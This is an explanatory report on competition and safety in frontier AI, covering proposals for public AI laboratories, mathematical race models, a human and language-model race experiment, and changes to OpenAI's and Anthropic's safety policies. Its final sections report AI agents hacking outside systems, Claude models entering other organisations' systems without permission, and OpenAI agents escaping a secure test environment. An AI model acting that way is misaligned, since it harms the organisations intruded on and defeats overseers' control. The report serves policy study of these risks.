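Supporters complain that the EU has adopted the idea's name but not its substance. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single research centre with long-term public funding and warn against diluting or repackaging the idea. The EU's funding limits support their complaint. Each of its existing "AI factories", which provide computing power to startups and universities, can spend at most €400 million on that computing power. According to the Centre for Future Generations, this would buy about 5,000 leading chips, at a time when OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000.

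*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider partnership of "bridge powers", medium-sized economies with strong AI research. Its 29 authors include Hoos and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The paper argues that the partners should pool computing power, data and researchers to build their own frontier models, because otherwise they would have to depend on American or Chinese systems or do without the best ones. Its most hopeful figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That overstates how many the partnership could recruit, because it includes people who left those countries long ago and now earn very large salaries in California.

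Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made the fullest safety case for a pooled project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* in December 2024. He argues that everyone is exposed to the dangers of superhuman AI, so no single company or country should develop it for its own benefit. He says the best safety and security specialists are scattered among competing developers, and each can help only one. A joint civilian project could bring them together, and if it were far ahead of everyone else, it could take its time. Companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then develop more capable models. Brundage admits that the plan is undeveloped and that companies and governments would need strong incentives to join.

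MacAskill's *An international project to develop AGI* (Forethought) has a similar aim. He favours a coalition of democracies with at least a short-term monopoly on artificial general intelligence, so that the coalition can slow down at the most dangerous moments and no single country controls the result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, and rejects a joint project with China as infeasible and undesirable. These plans combine public steering with staying ahead.

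### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland has already built a public model, Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and trained it on a public supercomputer in Lugano. They publish the model and its training data and code, so outsiders can check how they made it. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also understand images and audio.

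People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, some of them too sensitive to send to a foreign company. About 40 percent of its training data is in languages other than English. But it remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at a Swiss company that uses it estimated that the first version was two years behind the best American models when it was released.

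Switzerland does not seem to be an example of the safety-first public entrant in the economists' model, although UChicago News presents it as one. CSCS (2026) quotes a leader of the Swiss Apertus project as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A developer in California has no reason to slow down in response to a cautious Swiss university model that is two years behind its own. Apertus is better evidence for a more modest form of public steering, in which the government pays for openness, privacy and neglected languages. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports one attempt to extend this approach. Current AI, an organisation founded at the 2025 Paris summit on AI, is mobilising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial systems, and has built a prototype chatbot on Apertus.

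### Would a public laboratory become another racer?

A public laboratory far behind the leading AI companies can hardly influence them, but one that comes close may start to race them.

The European proposals give some reason to worry about the second outcome. The Centre for Future Generations wants its institution to improve Europe's competitiveness from the start and to be able to push the limits of the most advanced AI one day. Abecassis and colleagues hope their partners will reach the frontier and perhaps surpass it. A laboratory with these goals could still be careful, but finance ministers who had spent tens of billions on it would want results. National projects could be worse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that putting all US development into one government project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present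 system does.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes a related objection from the other side. It argues that politicians might accept a new laboratory trying to catch up, but that this would do little for safety. Merging the leading companies into one project and pausing the rest could help a great deal, but the companies' chief executives are unlikely to agree. The article instead proposes an international agreement on red lines, meaning abilities or uses of AI that no developer may pursue, followed by an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

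This criticism is fair to most plans for a new frontier laboratory, but less so to Brundage and MacAskill, who would reduce the number of competitors rather than add one, provided the leading companies joined. A laboratory also does not have to reach the frontier to do useful safety work. If researchers found a reliable way to detect deception in a medium-sized model, companies could try it on larger ones. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, and a laboratory without access to them could miss it.

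The case for public steering would be weaker if companies cut their own safety budgets when public money arrived, if they kept moving at the same speed beside a cautious public competitor, or if public laboratories abandoned their caution once they neared the frontier.

### Are the policies too small to matter?

Sceptics first point out that the public projects are much smaller than planned spending on AI infrastructure in the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues reported that American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on it in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion.

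| Project | Money | Yearly amount compared with US companies' 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed European CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | About 4 percent |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years | Less than 0.2 percent |
| US call for projects using AI in science, 2026 | $293 million | Less than 0.1 percent |

The US call is part of the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI. It funds work on problems such as nuclear energy and biotechnology, so even this small sum is not mainly for building better or safer AI models.

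The gap in computing power is similar. According to data that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had computing power equal to about 1.08 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, while the other six members of the G7 had the equivalent of 79,000 between them. They projected that the cost of a single leading training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster for it would cost $20.6 billion. One such cluster would use more than half of a €30 billion budget. Abecassis and colleagues answer that clever methods can partly make up for less money, and cite DeepSeek. Its models show that a developer can come close to the frontier cheaply, but companies with more money can copy its methods too.

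The sceptics are probably right that grants of the present size cannot do much to change the pace of frontier AI. They are less convincing about its direction, because safety research starts from a much smaller base. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* argues that a public institution could overtake industry in safety research, since leading companies put far more into making AI capable than into making it safe. It is therefore more useful to compare a safety grant with other spending on safety than with the price of a data centre.

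Spending is also a poor measure of how much visas matter. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, despite its abundant computing power and data. If a few hundred people are that hard to replace, a rule that decides where they may work could matter more than its administrative cost suggests. The sceptical view would be wrong about visas if changing the rules moved those researchers and their work from one country to another.

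Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts for a different reason that the race to the frontier deserves so much attention. According to Liu, Ding argues that the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy will gain the decisive advantage. If he is right, visas and research money could matter through the thousands of engineers who put AI to use in factories and hospitals, even if they never advance the frontier. The policies would then be more important for national prosperity, but we still would not know whether they make the most dangerous models safer.

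## What models say about competition and safety

Researchers can't run the AI race both with and without an investment rule, so much of what they believe about competition and safety comes from mathematical models. A race model describes a few competitors, their options and their goals. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change alone. Such models are good for checking whether an argument is logically consistent and which facts it depends on, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is, because the modellers choose most of the numbers.

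### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race that later modellers keep returning to. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's level of safety is the chance that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

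A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.8, Team B has 0.5, and both know this. With enmity at 1, B gets nothing if A wins, so B will give up almost any amount of safety to overtake A. If A chose a safety of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.3. B could beat that with a safety just below 0.2, and it would accept the resulting 80 percent chance of disaster. A can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. B cannot beat that score even with no precautions, so A wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

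With enmity at 0.5, A can set its safety at 0.6 and still win. B would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake A, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because a 30 percent chance of its own success is worth no more to B than a 60 percent chance of A's. The chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In general, the winner's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

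In this formula, capability affects the danger only through the gap between the teams, so the danger would stay the same if both gained 0.2. If only B gained 0.2, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and the chance of disaster at full enmity would rise to 90 percent.

This supports Aschenbrenner's hope that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it for safety. However, the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it, while a real company might prefer to extend its lead. Also, only the lead over the second-ranked team matters, so slowing a Chinese developer in fourth place has no effect if the runner-up is another American company.

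Armstrong and colleagues study races in general by drawing each team's capability at random and averaging over the results. The table uses their formulas with capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
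| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them both make a disaster more likely in this model. Adding teams raises the risk because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone. But extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then probably skilled enough to be careful.

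Surprisingly, teams that don't know where they stand (the first column) take more care than teams that do. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more, the chances of disaster for two fully hostile teams are 0, 33 and 42 percent, from left to right. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing.

### Is it safer to know where a rival stands?

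If that result applied to AI, Epoch AI and CAISI would be making the race more dangerous by publishing how far apart the developers are, and inspections under an agreement with China might do the same.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces the result to the original model's extreme assumption that the slightest advantage wins the race for certain. The paper replaces this assumption with a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage improves a competitor's chance of winning. Publishing both competitors' capabilities then leads them to cut more corners if they are level and fewer if they are far apart. The added danger outweighs the benefit only when the race is very decisive. In less decisive races, it is often safer for everyone to know both capabilities than for each competitor to know only its own.

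Emery and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as their historical example. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay so that the physicists could do more calculations. According to Emery and colleagues, the government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

The commercial AI race does not look very decisive so far. The top score on Epoch AI's index passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in November 2026, and customers can switch between companies' models. Openness about capabilities should therefore do more good than harm at present. A race to build AI that improves itself could be far more decisive, because a small head start might grow quickly.

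Emery and colleagues also model a case in which the losing competitor's AI causes part of the danger. This makes the race riskier because losers tend to take the fewest precautions. Each competitor can also rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own, the same temptation that underlies the hazard externality.

### More companies and more resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a company's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while investing in safety delays the technology but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe. When the industry's resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

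In the model, companies keep racing above a critical market size even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it might as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders invest billions in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. They may want a rule that slows everyone. But a market leader might also ask for regulation to protect its position, as Karpf suspects of Anthropic, and the model gives no way to tell the two motives apart.

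The effect of extra resources on safety changes at the same market size. More resources per company always bring the technology sooner. When there are few companies, they can also make it safer, presumably because companies that still expect to gain from the technology use some of the resources to protect that gain. They make it more dangerous when there are many companies. A limit on computing power or capital can therefore make the technology less safe in a small industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the remaining ones enough support to work on both safety and capability. It is hard to say whether today's industry is above or below that size, with four American companies near the front and a larger group in China a few months behind.

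In the model, a company also has a selfish reason for restraint. If it can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, and that too few companies then enter the market. They also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike. Leaks of know-how between developers probably make their systems more alike, so leaks could affect safety even when they don't change who is ahead.

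### When both competitors could stop

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither sped up. RAND's model of competing states, named after the dilemma, suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes everything and that both sides suffer the same catastrophe whoever causes it. The catastrophe then cancels out when each side compares deploying now with waiting, so both race as if there were no risk, however large it is.

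The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision only if each side expects the other to deploy soon anyway. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason not to deploy.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when mutual restraint is possible. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing at the same speed as safety knowledge.

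Suppose two companies can either race at full speed or pace themselves to safety knowledge, which advances half as fast. At full speed, a company's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of 2 a year, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a rate of 1 a year. If both companies race instead of pacing, the growth rate of each company's profits rises by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 a year. If the disaster rate beyond the safety threshold is constant and below 0.5 a year, both companies do better by racing, and they cannot sustain pacing.

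A leader that slows to the safe pace for a while, even though its rival keeps racing, gives up half a unit of speed. Each unit is worth 2 a year, so the leader loses 1 a year. If the disaster rate is above 1, slowing down is worth that loss, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do. For any safety speed g, own effect α and rival effect β, the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1 become (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

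These rates are unrealistically high, since a disaster rate of 1 a year means a 63 percent chance of disaster within the year, but the order of the three ranges does not depend on them. A company has no reason to hold back if it thinks the risk is small, and in this model it counts only its own lost profits, so it may race at a level of risk the public would not accept.

In the middle range, the companies need to coordinate, but none has to sacrifice itself. Some company leaders describe their situation this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said, when asked in January 2026, that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

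Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a careful company gives up less speed. If safety knowledge advanced at three quarters of full speed in the example, the cut-offs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and two companies facing a disaster rate of 0.6 would no longer be in the range where they might race forever. This is a good argument for funding safety research, which could slow the race as well as make the resulting AI safer. But if the risk starts at zero and grows gradually as AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

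Secrecy, by contrast, makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that can hide its best model for six months can race for those six months while its rival paces. If the safety speed is half the racing speed, the company gains three months' worth of capability before the rival notices. In the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay in detection stays within a limit. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, which would shorten the delay.

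*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a company that stops can never restart, and danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each company sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a company whose rival stood still would find a little more progress not worth the risk. If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Two sensible companies will also race until disaster if each suspects strongly enough that the other is a fanatic that will never stop.

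Small improvements in monitoring can do harm. At an intermediate level of trust, somewhat faster detection means each company loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop. If both wait, neither stops early. Only much faster detection gives them a reason to stop early again. A weak inspection agreement could therefore be worse than none, although this depends on the special assumption that stopping is permanent.

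### A takeoff of 18 months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three companies. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the model, going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI reaches each new level, but it also means more months of living with AI that is already dangerous.

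Gan's central quantity is the value of a month, defined as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard. Cumulative hazard, H, is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When the three companies race, one more month of delay would lower H by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

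A company accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month exceeds a hurdle. For the industry as a whole, the hurdle is the discount rate, the 0.25 percent of value lost for each month the rewards are delayed. A company that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so its hurdle triples to 0.75 percent. This increase of 0.5 percentage points is the hazard externality. Arriving early also improves the company's chance of winning a commercial prize at the others' expense, which adds 7.5 points and brings the hurdle to about 8.3 percent.

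For N companies, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the discount rate, π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth, and κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning. At Gan's value of κ, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
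|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes the row for three racing companies rather than deriving it. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety research, that the prize is worth half of the industry's final value, and that computing power doubles every six months. Gan then sets κ so that three companies choose the assumed speed, and sets the productivity of safety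 research so that a year's pause at the start lowers the risk to 40 percent, a figure that is also the AI Futures Project's judgement.

The 69 months and the 6 percent follow from these inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, an unlimited common rule still lowers it to 3.8 percent. The assumption that safety research yields new knowledge over time matters more. Without it, a slower takeoff would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Gan's model also counts danger only until the takeoff ends, which biases it towards long delays if dangers remain afterwards.

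A common rule with no time limit is close to a ban on capability research. The version that adds at most a year is more relevant to current proposals, since Amodei asks for an extra year or two. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, a large drop for one year, but the chance is still 47 percent.

Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the effect of one company slowing down alone. If one of the three companies cut its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would still be 57 percent. The rivals would not react to a very small cut, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. Gan also expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, because it lets each company choose its speed.

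Better safety research reduces the risk, but the companies use part of the gain to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 percent once the companies sped up. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk under racing would fall to 54 percent. Combining that share with an unlimited common rule would bring the risk down to 4.1 percent.

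The one other way to slow the race in this model is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. Real companies publish late and withhold a lot, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that leaks always make a race more dangerous.

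### The three policies in terms of the models

None of these models contains an investment rule or a visa quota, so every link in the table from a policy to a model quantity is an inference. The effects of those quantities on danger come from the models.

| Policy | Quantity it would change (inference) | Predicted effect on danger (model result) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment controls | Size of lead: longer if they slow the second-ranked developer | Lower |
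| Inbound screening | Resources: less capital for American startups | Higher with few companies, lower with many |
| Inbound screening | Number of racers: fewer startups reach the frontier | Usually lower |
| Looser visa rules | Size of lead: longer if the leader gains most, shorter if the runner-up does | Lower if longer, higher if shorter |
| Looser visa rules | Number of racers: more companies with immigrant founders | Usually higher |
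| Looser visa rules | Safety productivity: more skilled safety researchers | Lower, partly offset by faster racing |
| Public funding for safety research | Safety productivity: more knowledge from each month of work | Lower, partly offset by faster racing |
| Public funding for general AI research | Resources: cheaper progress for every developer | Lower with few companies, higher with many; AI arrives sooner either way |

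Public funding for safety research has the clearest support in these models. In Gan's model it lowers the danger even while companies race, and in Fudenberg and Koh's it makes mutual restraint easier. But Gan's example requires a 25 percent rise in the whole field's productivity, which would be hard to achieve with a small grant programme.

The prediction for investment controls is less certain than its row suggests, because the models give different results for leaks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, know-how that reaches the runner-up narrows the gap and forces the leader to cut corners. In Gan's, companies that expect every discovery to spread at once have little reason to hurry. Both results can hold if timing matters, with a sudden leak tightening a close race and a predictable flow of knowledge lowering the reward for getting ahead. In that case, an investment rule that stopped occasional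 leaks to a close rival would make the race safer, but one that made discoveries more exclusive in general could make developers hurry more.

The effect of visas depends on who hires the researchers. If the two leading companies gain equally from new researchers, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In reality, both companies would probably reach dangerous capabilities sooner, when less is known about safety. Governments can use work visas to influence which country a researcher works in, but they have much less influence over whether that person works for the leader, for its closest rival or on safety.

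Investment and visa rules could also affect trust, which none of the four quantities measures. If Chinese officials see a new restriction as proof that the United States will never slow down, *Racing to Ruin* implies that they have less reason to slow down themselves. The size of that effect is unknown.

### What the models leave out

The disasters in these models are mostly accidents, such as losing control of an AI system, so a single developer usually looks safest. The models leave out the danger, raised by Rendall and colleagues, that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator. They also leave out the danger of a war that starts because one country is about to win. For anyone who takes those dangers seriously, the results about the number of racers are not enough reason to merge everyone into one project.

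Most of the models also assume that safety slows development, so they leave out safeguards that companies might add to win customers. The modelled competitors calculate the risks and respond to them consistently, which people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory version of the race in which players' unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition rather than the level of risk.

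The models also include only one layer of competitors, either companies or countries. In the real race, companies compete within countries that also compete with each other, and the three policies act mainly where these layers meet. An American rule might widen the gap between the US and China while leaving Anthropic and OpenAI as close as before. The models have no formula for combining those two gaps. If Anthropic fears OpenAI most, its safety work should depend mainly on the gap between the two companies. If it fears China most, or if the US government sets the pace, the national gap matters more.

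Finally, the models leave out how long policies take to work. A research grant may pay for a doctoral student who publishes useful safety work four years later, and a visa may admit someone who needs several years to become a leading researcher. To help in an 18-month takeoff, both the grant and the visa would have to be issued well before it began.

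## What experiments and company conduct show about racing

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people choose between speed and safety when they have a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, pairs of strangers acted as rival companies in an online race.

### An experiment with pairs of players

In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth 1 step, and an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players could not plan for the end, and the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Players also earned a few points each round, always more for an unsafe move than for a safe one.

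The only drawback of unsafe moves was the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who moved unsafely in a third of the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 20 percent chance of a setback.

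These rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for a player in a nine-round race.

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe, eight safe | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
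| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two players who race at full speed do slightly better than two careful ones under the 10 percent maximum, but lose almost everything under the 90 percent maximum.

Before collecting any data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 and that a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90. One reason may be that, as the table shows, a single unsafe move against a careful rival earns almost as much at 90 percent as at 60, so the temptation to edge ahead hardly changes.

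The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the groups also differed in other ways. About 69 percent of the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference in unsafe choices between the groups was not statistically significant.

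The main positive findings come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers planned only after seeing the data. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and found that people tended to copy a rival's unsafe move. Among players whose own last move was safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607), enough to raise a 50 percent chance of moving unsafely to 65 percent. A different regression, which accounted for some pairs playing less safely overall than others, estimated the multiplier at only 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

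The finding in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players had moved safely, each step a player fell behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.3. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was the opposite, with falling behind lowering the odds of another. The effect of position is also hard to separate from a player's willingness to take risks, because unsafe moves put reckless players in the lead. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

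### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how language models played the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. Humans chose it 56 percent of the time.

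GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but it chose its moves differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but a weak predictor of the model's. Claude Opus 5 behaved most like the calculating competitors in race models. It moved unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when that risk was high, which fits the earnings in the table.

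A sentence in the prompt about an executive's attitude to risk changed the models' behaviour far more than their position in the race did. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players and no such description, GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. With a bold description, it did so 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that unsafe moves had put the boldest players in front, a problem that also makes the human result hard to interpret.

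The models may not always have tracked their position in the race correctly. When the researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules of the game correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for company leaders in this kind of research. But the large effect of one sentence of instruction is relevant to companies that let AI agents make development decisions.

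### From a £2 prize to a company

The experiment's main limitation, more than its small prize, is that a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. A company's risks can also harm others, so companies have a weaker selfish reason to be careful than the players had. On the other hand, companies have reputations to protect, regulators to answer to and employees who object, and their leaders can talk to one another.

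Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people less careful. That would require a comparison group playing alone. The experiment suggests that strangers with no contact and little at stake may respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. Frontier developers have far more at stake, and some have put a similar response in writing.

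### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework* for the most severe risks, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the exception.

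The conditions make this exception more careful than the copying in the experiment. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and the least careful developer could set the standard that the others only have to beat. The exception may also change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The decision followed the Hugging Face incident and a finding that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability.

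In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

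The new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, argues that if one responsible developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model only partly supports this argument, because in the model the danger still falls when one company nearly halts. The argument is stronger if the company that pauses does most of the useful safety research, but every developer has a motive to believe that it is that company.

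Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his counterpart at Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

These changes are the most direct evidence that competition affects safety policy, because Anthropic named competition as a reason. A company may blame its rivals for a change it wanted anyway, but Anthropic's reputation had little to gain from this one. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every developer's safety promises worthless. That last conclusion goes too far, because removing a promise to pause doesn't show that Anthropic tests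 its models less, and the current policy provides for regular risk reports and external review of those reports.

### Shortened tests and halted training

Evidence about what developers do is less complete than evidence about what they promise. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

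Both reports fit the theory that racing crowds out safety work, but neither rules out other explanations. Reviews can become shorter because testers have automated them, and executives also ignore warnings in industries where nobody is racing. Developers other than OpenAI have had control problems too. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Failures at several competing companies might result from the pressure they share or from an unsolved technical problem.

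There is also evidence of restraint. In late September, OpenAI said its agents had escaped a secure test environment again and it was pausing training for a second time, according to a headline published alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu adds that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

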